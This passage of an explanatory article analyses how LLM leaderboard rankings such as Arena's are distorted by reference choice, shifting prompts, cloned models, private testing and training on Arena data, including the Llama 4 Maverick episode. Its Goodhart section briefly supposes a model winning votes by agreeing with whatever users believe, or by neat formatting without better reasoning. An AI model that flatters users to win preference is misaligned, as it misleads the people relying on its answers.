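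Rankings from MT-Bench, in which experts judge answers to a prepared set of prompts, were much more stable in both studies. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because of the experts and the carefully written prompts. But MT-Bench compares only six models, and Huang and colleagues also found that a ranking's sensitivity depends on the gaps between scores, so wide gaps may explain part of the difference.

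### Comparing every model with the same opponent

Comparing every model with the same single opponent prevents a new model from changing the others' results, but the ranking then depends on the opponent. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, two benchmarks in which an AI model judges the answers, use this method, mainly because comparing every pair is expensive. In the A-B-C example, B ranks above A if C is the opponent, because B wins 80% against C and A wins only 60%. If A or B is the opponent, A ranks above B.

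Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much the choice of reference model affects a ranking. They had five AI judges compare 22 models in every possible pair on 750 prompts, for 866,250 comparisons, and then tried each model as the only reference. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking based on the mid-range Gemma 3 27B ordered 5 of the 231 pairs of models differently from the full comparison, while the ranking based on o3, the strongest model, ordered 21 differently. Agreement with Arena's human ranking ranged from 66% of pairs with o3 as the reference to 79% with Qwen3 32B.

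The strongest model is a poor reference because nearly every model loses to it. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat all the other models, so comparisons with o3 on those prompts don't help rank the others. A very weak reference is also uninformative because nearly every model beats it. The choice of reference mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

Even a good reference model leaves many comparisons uninformative. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting that one model wins 55% of the informative comparisons with another would take 1,012 prompts with the most informative reference and 1,372 with o3, but the benchmark has only 750. They recommend avoiding a single reference where possible and otherwise choosing a model of middling strength. These problems don't apply to Arena's text leaderboard, where models meet many different opponents and Mixtral's score was set at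 1,114 points only to anchor the scale.

### Retired models and changing prompts

A retired model no longer takes part in new battles, but its old votes can still affect the scores. Arena may retire a model when it is no longer publicly available, when a newer version exists, or when several companies offer cheaper and strictly better models. It publishes a list of retired models. Fleisig and colleagues mention earlier complaints that Arena retired models without notice, but say the extent of the problem is disputed.

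Arena's weighting corrects for how often two models meet, and Arena states that this keeps the scores unbiased no matter how often it shows each model. But the weighting can't correct for what users were asking when the models met. Suppose an old model and a new one are equally good and would split the votes evenly on any mix of prompts. Each wins 60% of votes against the same rival on coding prompts and 40% on everything else. The old model met the rival when only 20% of prompts were about coding, so it won 44% of the votes (0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40). Arena then retired it. The new model arrived when 80% of prompts were about coding, so it won 56%. If these are the only votes, the new model leads by 84 points, and the formula predicts that it would win 62% of battles against the old one.

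This example exaggerates the change in prompts, but the mix of prompts on Arena does change, as it did in May 2026 when Arena began counting votes from converted direct chats. Arena also planned to add such votes from the previous two months, and warned that this might slightly change the scores of models active at the time. A model retired before March could not gain any of these votes.

Anchoring doesn't solve this. If the anchor is an old model that is bad at coding, a shift towards coding prompts can raise the scores of all the newer models even though none has improved. Giving less weight to old data helps more. In July 2026 Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards using only votes from that month onwards, and Agent Arena gives recent sessions more weight. But fewer votes mean wider margins of error, and a retired model has no recent votes. If old and new models had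 no opponents in common, even indirectly, no method could place them on one scale from the votes alone.

### When the same prompt counts many times

The mix of prompts can also change a ranking, even when the set of models stays the same. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models on 500 prompts from an Arena-based benchmark, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They then added copies of prompts on which the top-ranked model, also Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. After 250 additions, the model had dropped well down the Elo ranking, although its answers had not changed.

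Liu and colleagues propose a rating that such repetition doesn't affect. They treat evaluation as a game with three players. The first picks a prompt to separate two models, the second picks a model to win on that prompt, and the third picks a challenger. The ratings come from an equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. A model's rating is what the second player would gain or lose by switching to it. Prompts that separate the strongest models therefore count most, and copies of a prompt share its weight instead of adding to it.

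Making copies share weight takes an extra step. A game can have many equilibria, and a standard way of choosing one starts by spreading weight evenly over all the options. With one copy of the first prompt and four of the second, the first would get a fifth of the weight instead of half. Liu and colleagues measure how similar the options are and count identical ones as one, so the first prompt gets half the weight again. With this change, Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed in first place in their ranking even with 500 added prompts. The method also protects the ranking against exact copies of models.

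The method needs a result for every pair of models on every prompt. Liu and colleagues expect it to be hard to scale beyond tens of models, whereas Arena's text board lists 427. The guarantee covers only exact copies, although near-copies of prompts changed the ranking only gradually. A small set of prompts that separate the leading models strongly influences the ratings. Since Gemini 1.5 Pro judged its own answers, its first place is weak evidence that it was the best model.

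Counting repeated prompts in full can also be reasonable. If a thousand people ask for help with a job application, a company choosing a default model for them has good reason to give that request more weight than one that a single person makes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring repeated votes goes against the spirit of voting theory, but they are concerned about the kind of model that averaging rewards. In their simulation, models built to maximize an Elo score came to specialize in whichever skills the prompts tested most often, while models built to maximize the equilibrium rating improved across a wider range of skills.

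## How near-copies of a model affect the ranking

Duplicate models can distort a ranking, as duplicate prompts can. Arena's boards contain many near-copies, models almost identical to another in the comparison set. A company may enter a new version of a model while the old one is still listed, or enter a large and a small model trained in much the same way. Bradley-Terry scoring treats two near-copies like any other pair of models, and choice theorists have known since 1960 why this can cause errors.

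### Luce's choice axiom and the product rule

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule for choices that vary from one occasion to the next. Each option has a positive value *v*, which Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, interpret as a measure of desirability. The chance of choosing an option from a menu is its value divided by the total value of the menu:

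P(A from the menu A, B, C) = *v*A / (*v*A + *v*B + *v*C)

Under Luce's choice axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available. For example, if tea has a value of 2 and coffee a value of 1, a customer picks tea two thirds of the time. Adding juice, with a value of 1, lowers tea's share to a half and coffee's to a quarter, but customers still pick tea twice as often as coffee.

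People often call Luce's axiom independence of irrelevant alternatives, a name it shares with Arrow's condition. Luce's axiom describes how people choose, so observation can refute it, whereas Arrow's condition is a requirement for voting rules.

Arena's votes can't test Luce's axiom directly, because that requires a menu of at least three answers. What they can test is a consequence of it that Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, call the product rule. A's odds against B are *v*A/*v*B, and B's odds against C are *v*B/*v*C. Multiplying the two cancels *v*B and leaves A's odds against C:

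odds of A over B × odds of B over C = odds of A over C

Bradley-Terry scores rely on the same rule, because they are the logarithms of Luce's values and adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds.

### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that Luce's axiom fails when two options are nearly identical. His example used two recordings of the same piece of music, which later writers replaced with a red bus and a blue bus. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes the blue bus half the time, and then a red bus starts running on the same route at the same speed. Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* shows that under Luce's rule, the car's share drops from a half to a third. But a commuter who doesn't care about colour would still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses.

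Gul and colleagues give a version with a train and three buses. Offered the train and any one bus, a traveller picks the bus 60% of the time. When all four are available, the traveller might still take the train 40% of the time and each bus 20%. Luce's rule can't produce these shares, because the 60% implies values of 3 for each bus and 2 for the train, which would leave the train with 2/11 of the trips, or 18%. Gul and colleagues propose that people first choose a feature, such as being a bus, and then choose among the options that have it.

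Near-copies can also violate the product rule when people compare only two options at a time, as on Arena. Suppose half of all travellers prefer the train to the red bus, and the blue bus is identical to the red one but a penny cheaper. Hardly anyone would give up the train to save a penny, so the blue bus would also get about half the votes against the train. Under the product rule, a vote between the two buses should then be split about evenly. But nearly everyone would choose the blue bus, because price is the only difference between them.

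Two versions of a language model may be like the two buses. They tend to do badly on the same prompts, and the same voters tend to dislike their style. Their shared strengths and weaknesses cancel out when a voter compares them, so a small difference in quality should decide the vote more often than between unrelated models.

### Votes between related models on Arena

Bakshi and colleagues tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes for 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They used public names and documentation to label each pair of models as related or unrelated before looking at any votes, and then added a multiplier *k* to the Bradley-Terry formula:

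log-odds that A beats B = *k*(*a* − *b*)

For unrelated pairs *k* is 1. A higher value means that votes are more one-sided than the scores imply.

| Relation | Example | Pairs | *k*, ties dropped | 95% interval | *k*, ties as half wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | GPT-4 from March and June 2023 | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.19 |
| Sizes in one generation | Llama 3 8B and 70B | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.10 |
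| Other models from one lab | Llama 2 and Llama 3 | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.06 |

The multiplier is larger for more closely related models. With a multiplier of 1.37, a pair that the scores predict will split 55 to 45 actually splits 57 to 43, and a predicted 70 to 30 split becomes 76 to 24.

Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against shared opponents implied that it would win 60.3%. The direct votes put its lead at about 105 Arena points, compared with 73 from the shared opponents. The margin of error on the 64.7% is only about one percentage point.

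Voters also called more ties between related models, in 44% of votes between versions and 43% between sizes, compared with 35% between unrelated models. Voters therefore tend either to see no difference between near-copies or to agree on which is better. Much of the effect disappears when a tie counts as half a win for each side (last column of the table), because the extra ties bring the result closer to even.

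Bakshi and colleagues checked whether timing could explain the pattern, because Arena shows new models heavily at launch and often against their predecessors. Giving each model a separate score for every week made little difference. Unrelated models that arrived within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. A smaller set of votes from 2025, on 53 newer models, gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Together these were clearly above 1, but there was too little data to establish this for each one separately.

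The effect seems to depend on how alike the answers look. In the 2025 data, similar wording predicted one-sided votes so well that knowing which models were related added almost nothing. In the 2024 data, similar formatting was the best predictor, and knowing which models were related still improved the prediction. Similarity of meaning was a weaker predictor in both years.

These results show that the scores mispredict votes between relatives, but not why. Voters may be comparing the few details that differ, as with the buses. Or they may disagree about features the relatives share. If some voters dislike everything a company's models write, their votes make those models' results against other companies' models more mixed, but don't affect how the company's models compare with each other. Bakshi and colleagues can't distinguish between the two explanations using Arena's votes.

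#### A test with three answers

Bakshi and colleagues tested Luce's axiom itself with AI judges, which they could show three answers at once. Eight inexpensive models answered 200 Arena prompts, and four judges made 138,400 choices among two or three unlabelled answers. Some sets of three contained answers from model A, a near-copy of A and an unrelated model T. In others, a second unrelated model, about as strong as the near-copy, replaced it. Under Luce's axiom, the odds of a judge choosing T over A should be the same in both kinds of set. If the near-copy takes votes mainly from A, as the red bus does from the blue one, T should do better against A when the near-copy is present.

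Across all prompts combined, T's odds against A were about 10% higher when the near-copy was present, with a 95% interval from 5% to 17%. When choices were compared on the same prompt, the increase was only about 3%, and the interval included zero, though two of the four judges still showed a clear effect.

The overall effect can be larger because related models are good at the same things. Suppose A and its near-copy each have a Luce value of 4 on coding prompts and 1 on poetry. Of the two unrelated models, T has 1 on coding and 4 on poetry, and U has 2 on both.

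| Menu | Prompt | A | T | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, T and A's near-copy | Coding | 44% | 11% | 44% |
| | Poetry | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| | Average | 31% | 39% | 31% |
| A, T and U | Coding | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| | Poetry | 14% | 57% | 29% |
| | Average | 36% | 36% | 29% |

The judges in this example obey Luce's axiom exactly on every prompt. A beats T by four to one on coding and loses by four to one on poetry, regardless of the third answer. Yet on average, T leads A when the third answer is the near-copy's and ties with A when it is U's. In the real experiment, related models did tend to succeed on the same prompts.

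The judges' choices are therefore weak evidence that a near-copy takes votes from the model it resembles on a single request. Evidence from people is no stronger. Bakshi and colleagues looked at an earlier dataset in which 1,396 people rated up to four answers on one screen, and found a clear effect only for Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1.

### Why the order hardly changes

One-sided votes between near-copies could in principle change which model ranks first. Suppose 55% of voters prefer A to B, and B's developer adds an older version of B that every voter ranks just below B. B now wins 45% of its votes against A and all of its votes against the older version, for an average of 72.5%. A wins 55% of its votes against each of the other two, so B moves into first place.

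On Arena the effect is far smaller. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the scores for family relations, the new order had a rank correlation of 0.9999 with the old one. Scores changed by 2.2 points on average, and none changed by more than 8. No model changed rank by more than three places, and no two closely related models swapped order.

About 89% of the votes in the data were between unrelated models. If a model scores 50 points above its relatives, the scores imply that it wins 57% of its votes against them. If it wins 60% instead, and those votes are a ninth of its total, a rough calculation puts the rise in its overall win share at about 0.3 percentage points, or about 2 Arena points. A correction based on how similar the answers were moved some models in the 2025 data by up to 21 points, mostly those whose answers were unlike other models' answers.

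The distortion matters more to a company that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one. Bakshi and colleagues simulated two ways of estimating this win rate. A thousand votes against unrelated opponents, converted to a win rate through the scores, gave a typical error of 3 percentage points, while a thousand direct votes between the two versions gave 1.5 points. Even unlimited votes against other opponents would leave an error of about 2.5 points, because the scores make the versions look more evenly matched than they are. Comparing the versions directly avoids this problem.

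### Clones when every vote fits the model

Clones can also help a developer when voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse developers who want one of their models to rank first, overall or on a narrower board such as the one for open models. Each developer can enter the same model several times under different names. All the entries are public, unlike in private testing, where a developer tries several versions and publishes only the best.

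The gain from entering near-copies of a model comes from luck. Each copy collects its own votes, so the copies' scores differ slightly, and the developer benefits from whichever scores highest. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery ticket effect. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies instead, it has 5 of the 14 entries and about a 36% chance.

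The gain grows with the margin of error. With a margin of 5 points either way, as September's leader had, the better of two copies would score on average about 1.4 points above its true value, and the best of five about 3 points. With a margin of 11 points, like that of a newly listed model, the gain would be about 3 points with two copies and 6.5 with five.

An extra copy also competes with every model already on the board, including the original. This new competitor effect can raise or lower any model's score, but Hays and colleagues prove that it is small when there are many models and many votes per pair. They conclude that a developer gains from copying any model that has a real chance of coming first but is not certain to, provided the board is large enough. If the models differ in quality, collecting more votes eventually removes this advantage, because luck no longer decides the order.

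Hays and colleagues estimated the effect with simulated votes, treating Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as each model's true quality. They copied one model at a time, up to five times, and recorded the best rank any of its copies achieved. Some models gained seven or more places from a single clone. The effect was largest on the boards for coding, expert prompts and longer conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models and many models with similar scores. The gains were much smaller on the text board, and they mostly disappeared for the very best and worst models.

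These simulations ranked models without ties. Arena's rank spreads would often show readers that a copy's higher place could be due to chance. However, the simulations also gave every pair of models the same number of votes, no matter how many copies joined. On a real site, copies would compete for a limited supply of votes, which would make all the scores less certain.

### Asking developers to rank their own models

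Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank, which requires each developer to rank its own models. The site computes Bradley-Terry scores as usual. If a model then outscores one that its developer ranked above it, the site lowers the first model's score to match the second's.

Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and names the first as the better one. If the first scores 1508 and the second 1502, both keep their scores. If the scores are reversed, both get 1502. Either way, the second copy can't raise the developer's best score above what the first one earned, because the developer had to choose between them before knowing which would be lucky. The site doesn't need to identify clones for this to work.

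The rule can also make scores more accurate. Suppose two different models have true scores of 1505 and 1500, but the scores estimated from votes are 1500 and 1506. If the developer has correctly ranked the first model higher, the rule lowers the second model's score to 1500, its true score. Hays and colleagues prove that, when developers rank their models correctly, the rule never increases the largest error on the leaderboard.

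In the simulations, clones gained almost nothing on average under this rule, although a few models still rose by up to about two places. The overall ranking was also closer to the true one, and in most tests it stayed closer even when developers misranked their models.

The rule assumes that developers know which of their models is better. If a developer ranks a weak model first, the developer's stronger models all drop to the weak model's score, and more votes won't correct this. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the rule only to models whose margins of error overlap, so that a clear difference in votes overrides the developer's ranking.

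Developers may also have a reason to give the wrong order. Suppose a company has a closed model that is slightly better than its open one. The closed model has no chance of leading the main board, but the open one could lead the board for open models. If the company truthfully names the closed model first and that model happens to score badly, the open model's score drops too. The company can protect its open model by naming it first. Applying the rule separately on each board removes this incentive, since the closed model isn't on the open board. The two models could then appear in different orders on different boards, which might confuse readers.

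A more serious problem is that models arrive one at a time. A developer could enter a copy, wait for its score, and then enter another copy and rank it above the first. Each new favourite keeps the score it earns, so the developer can repeat this until a copy scores high by chance. Hays and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover this case, which resembles how companies release models. The rule also doesn't address near-copies from different companies, such as two slightly altered versions of the same open model, because each company ranks only its own entries.

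### Clones when voters disagree

The lottery ticket effect disappears with enough votes, but clones can affect a ranking even when the site knows every win rate exactly. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves this for the standard way of training chatbots on human preferences, which scores answers with the Bradley-Terry formula. A method is robust in the paper's sense if adding an option almost identical to an existing one barely changes the scores. The standard method is not robust when people disagree, because it ranks options by their average win share and each copy counts as one more opponent.

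Among the A-B-C voters from the previous section, A wins 55% of votes against B and 60% against C, while B wins 80% against C. Suppose B's developer adds exact copies of B, and the site compares all pairs equally often. B and its copies each win half the votes against one another.

| Entries of B, including the original | A's average share | B's average share | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% | 62.5% | B |
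| 2 | 56.7% | 58.3% | B |
| 3 | 56.3% | 56.3% | Tie |
| 4 | 56.0% | 55.0% | A |

With enough copies of B, B loses first place. Its big wins over C count for less in its average as it faces more opponents other than C, while A gains opponents that it narrowly beats. The developer has therefore harmed its own model, whereas adding copies of C would have widened B's lead.

Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that resemble others. They place the answers in a space where similar ones are close together, then weight each answer by the share of the space nearest to it. In their illustration, three answers sit at corners of a square, and one has 37.5% of the weight. Adding a near-copy of that answer raises the pair's combined weight to 42%, and the other two answers lose only a few points. In the table's example, if copies shared the weight of one model, B would stay ahead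 of A however many copies it had.

Procaccia and colleagues tried this on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini. The same model simulated annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, descriptions about romance scored highest at first, but descriptions about art overtook them after the researchers added near-copies to the data. With the weighted method, the scores hardly changed. They present this as an illustration and draw no conclusion about how common near-copies are in practice.

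Using these weights on a leaderboard would require a measure of how similar two models are. This could be based on wording, formatting or meaning, and the measure best supported by the Arena data varies by period. A developer might also get full weight for a clone by making its answers look different.

Even a perfect measure of similarity would not remove the lottery ticket effect, because each clone would still get its own score from its own votes. With four entries of B and unlimited votes, You-Rank-We-Rank would leave A in first place rather than restore B, because it starts from the ordinary Bradley-Terry scores and can only lower them.

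## What happens when developers aim at the ranking

Developers can try to win votes when they decide which version of a model to publish, what to train it on and how its answers should look. A score may track quality less well once they do.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described this kind of failure in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, observing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Goodhart's law, as people now usually put it, is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, all of which can occur on a leaderboard.

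Regressional Goodhart can arise from chance alone. If a score equals quality plus random error, the model with the highest score probably has a lucky error as well as high quality. Someone who picks the leader from ten nearly equal models should therefore expect it to be slightly worse than its score. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable whenever a measure is inexact. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about rational agents, describes it as the easiest form to deal with, because anyone who knows the typical size of the errors can lower the top scores accordingly.

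Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down at the extremes. Models that win more votes may generally be more accurate, because blunders lose votes. But a model that wins far more votes than any earlier one may do so in a way none of them did, such as by agreeing with whatever the user believes. Its votes are then no longer a guide to its accuracy.

In the causal form of Goodhart's law, the measure and the goal rise together because they share a cause, and someone raises the measure without changing that cause. For example, if careful developers produce models that both reason well and format their answers neatly, neat formatting is a sign of good reasoning. Training a model to add headings may win votes from people who rely on that sign, but it won't improve the model's reasoning.

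Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with aims of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. On a leaderboard, readers want to know which model is best and each developer wants first place, so a developer may enter a version made for the leaderboard and release a different one.

Aiming at a measure can be useless or harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often the measure misses the goal by a very wide margin. Suppose that one version of a model in a thousand has a quirk that adds 200 points to its rating without improving its answers. A developer who tests ten versions will almost certainly miss the quirk and pick a good model, but one who tests several thousand will almost certainly find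 it and publish a version that has it, even if that version's answers are mediocre.

### The argument against relying on one leaderboard

Goodhart's law is a tendency, so it can't show by itself that any particular ranking is misleading. The argument against relying on one leaderboard needs four premises:

1. A vote measures what a user liked, which is related to the quality most readers care about but is not the same thing.
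2. A high place is worth a lot to a developer.
3. A developer can raise a score by methods that add less quality than the score suggests.
4. Some of these methods cost less than building a better model.

If all four are true, developers will probably use such methods, and a reader who sees only the scores can't tell how much of a lead came from them. To find out, the reader would need another measure that the same methods don't affect. This holds even if no one cheats or casts a false vote.

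Arena's own audit found only a weak correlation between preference and factual accuracy, which supports the claim that liking and quality differ. The dispute is mostly about how far developers can raise their rankings without improving their models, and whether pleasing voters counts as an improvement.

### What first place is worth

People bet on Arena's ranking. On the betting exchange Kalshi, a contract names one model and pays a dollar if that model is first on a given date. Kalshi's rules for these contracts, *TOPMODEL*, use Arena's leaderboard to decide the winner. Polymarket, a rival exchange, takes bets on which company has the best AI model and settles them the same way. According to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), both exchanges will settle their December contracts on the text leaderboard with style control removed, so longer answers can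 help a model rank first.

DeFi Rate's monthly figures add up to about $202 million in trading on Polymarket from August 2025 to October 2026. Monthly trading fell from $36 million in December 2025 to $4 million in October 2026. Developers receive none of this money for winning, but the trading shows how readily people treat first place on Arena as the meaning of "best". Reiter (2025) offered the self-described cynical view that researchers who work on language software want numbers and don't much care whether the numbers predict usefulness.

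Arena also earns money from the companies it ranks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid service, AI Evaluations, sells AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. By June 2026 the service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, though that income is not guaranteed because customers pay according to use. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, nearly twice as much as in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

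Arena therefore has a reason to keep large developers happy. It has an equally strong reason to keep the ranking credible, because nobody would pay for analyses from a leaderboard people no longer trusted. Arena has published its ranking code and some of its votes, so outsiders can check the calculation, but only on the released votes. A conflict of interest would be harder to spot if it affected the rules rather than the scores, such as the rules on how many unreleased versions a developer may test or how much user data it receives. The paid service itself helps developers learn what Arena's voters like.

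### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and announced that one of them, Maverick, had come second on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026) recounts what happened next. The news site TechCrunch noticed that Meta had credited the result, in its own materials, to an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, "optimized for conversationality". Researchers found that the Arena version used more emojis and gave longer, more polished answers than the one Meta had released. Arena then added the released version to the leaderboard, and news reports that month put it in 32nd place.

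In a statement on 8 April (quoted in Willison, 2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized for human preference. Arena also said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could judge the answers for themselves, and promised to update its policy.

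The case comes close to an experiment, because it compared two versions of one model that Meta had tuned differently, and they ranked thirty places apart. The gap doesn't show that the experimental version was ranked too high, since voters did prefer its answers. People were misled because they took one version's score for the other's, and more votes could not have corrected that.

### Private testing

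Three weeks later, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that Maverick's second place resulted from a wider practice. Their audit used records of two million battles and covered 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of them to voters less often than rival models. Others work at universities and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

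In private testing, a developer gives Arena unreleased versions of a model, each under an invented name. Arena reports the voting results to the developer, which can then release whichever version it likes. Publishing clones openly offers a similar advantage, but readers can see the losing entries.

Singh and colleagues examined a sample of 5,800 battles collected between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google, one from Reka, a small startup, and none from academic labs. Including Arena's leaderboard for image understanding brought Meta's total to 43. The researchers also point to how quickly the top-ranked model changed. A Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o on 20 November, and a new Gemini model on 21 November. They doubt that a company could develop two leading models in a week unless it was testing several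 versions in parallel.

Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena replied that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that large companies tested more because they built more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This weakens the charge of favouritism, but a rule open to everyone still gives the most help to developers who know about it and can afford to build dozens of versions.

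Arena's other defence was that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, so developers can't just report their highest score from testing. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, answered that a developer can still get the highest score published by releasing the version that earned it. Willison wanted a footnote beside each leading model listing how many versions the developer tested and the scores of those it held back.

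#### How much of the gain is luck

As with clones, some of the gain from private testing is luck. By the rough rule for margins of error, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of 174 × 2/√3,000, or about 6.3 points. The highest of 50 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so if a developer tests 50 equally good versions, the top one will look about 14 points better than it is (2.25 × 6.3).

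Arena's own estimate for 50 tests and 3,000 votes is about 11 points. Ties may explain the difference. In Bakshi and colleagues' data, 35% of votes between unrelated models are ties. If the same rate applies here and each tie counts as half a win, the standard error falls to 5.1 points and the gain from luck falls to about 11.5.

Versions of a model usually do differ, however. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, their measured scores have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21 points, and the best of 50 scores about 47 points above the average version. True differences account for 91% of the variance in measured scores (20²/21²), so about 43 of the 47 points would remain if new votes were collected. The table gives the same calculation for smaller numbers of versions, including Meta's 27.

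| Versions tested | Gain if all are equal (luck only) | Gain if they differ by 20 points | Part that survives fresh votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 29 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 38 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 43 |

The size of the gain thus depends mainly on how much the versions differ, and the two sides assumed different amounts. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. By the same arithmetic, these figures imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. Arena fairly objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. But Arena's figure of 11 points seems to cover only luck, so it doesn't measure what a developer gains by choosing among versions that really differ.

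Singh and colleagues also tried private testing on Arena. They entered the same small Cohere model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena pointed out that the two margins of error overlap, as they should for identical models. But a developer who publishes the higher of two such scores still gains about 6 points on average. The researchers then entered two versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. That 38-point difference is larger than its margin of error of about 34 points, so voters probably did like one version more, but one pair can't show how much versions usually vary.

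Arena says the effect of luck disappears quickly as new votes arrive. The speed depends on whether Arena keeps the votes from private testing. If it discards them, the effect disappears at once, because new voters have no reason to favour the version that was lucky before. If it keeps them, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would still leave three fifths of the 14 points, or about 9. Getting below one point would take about 40,000 new votes.

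A version with a 43-point lead over the average version wins 56% of the votes between them, and it would keep that lead in new votes if the new voters resembled the old ones. Arena concluded that any large gain must come from a real improvement, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The lead is real on Arena's scale, but whether the chosen version is also better in the ways readers care about depends on why voters preferred it.

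### Training on Arena's data

Arena can also help developers by giving them data. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can collect every prompt the model receives in battles. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. On some days a single model from either company appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for one from Reka. Private testing adds to a developer's share. When the researchers increased their number of versions from one to three, their share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

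Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them. It also disputed the claim that open-source models had received only 8.8% of the data, and put the share of open models at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. Singh and colleagues report separate shares for fully open-source models (8.9%) and for models such as Llama whose weights are public but whose training data are not (29.7%). Together these add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

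Old prompts are useful to developers because users send some of them again. In a sample of 197,217 conversations, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates. A developer with one month's prompts therefore already has some of the prompts that models will be tested on the next month. Arena counts only a sample of the most frequent prompts, which reduces this advantage, but developers can also learn from the data what kinds of things users ask.

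To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in their training data. Arena battles made up 0% of the data for the first copy, 30% for the second and 70% for the third. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, the fixed benchmark that Arena built from its users' prompts.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
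|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the 112% relative gain that the paper reports. It would correspond to about 200 points on Arena's scale, enough to bring the model from far behind Llama to level with it. Arena replied that the experiment isn't evidence about its leaderboard, because Arena-Hard uses fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters. The researchers had chosen Arena-Hard because its ranking correlates at 98.6% with Arena's. But that correlation comes from comparing models in general, and Goodhart's law gives reason to doubt that it holds for a model trained on the kind of prompt the test contains. The experiment makes a large gain in votes plausible, but we can't infer the size of that gain from it.

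Singh and colleagues take the flat scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, as a sign that the model had adapted to Arena without getting better in general. But MMLU is a poor test of general improvement, because practice at answering open-ended requests from real people may well make a model more helpful to them without improving its knowledge of subjects such as chemistry or law. A fairer test would have a different group of users compare the three copies on their own requests.

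### How the rules have changed

*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended publishing the score of every privately tested version, with no option to withdraw it, and limiting each developer to a small number of private versions at once, such as three. Arena's reply promised a milder change, which was to mark a released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel.

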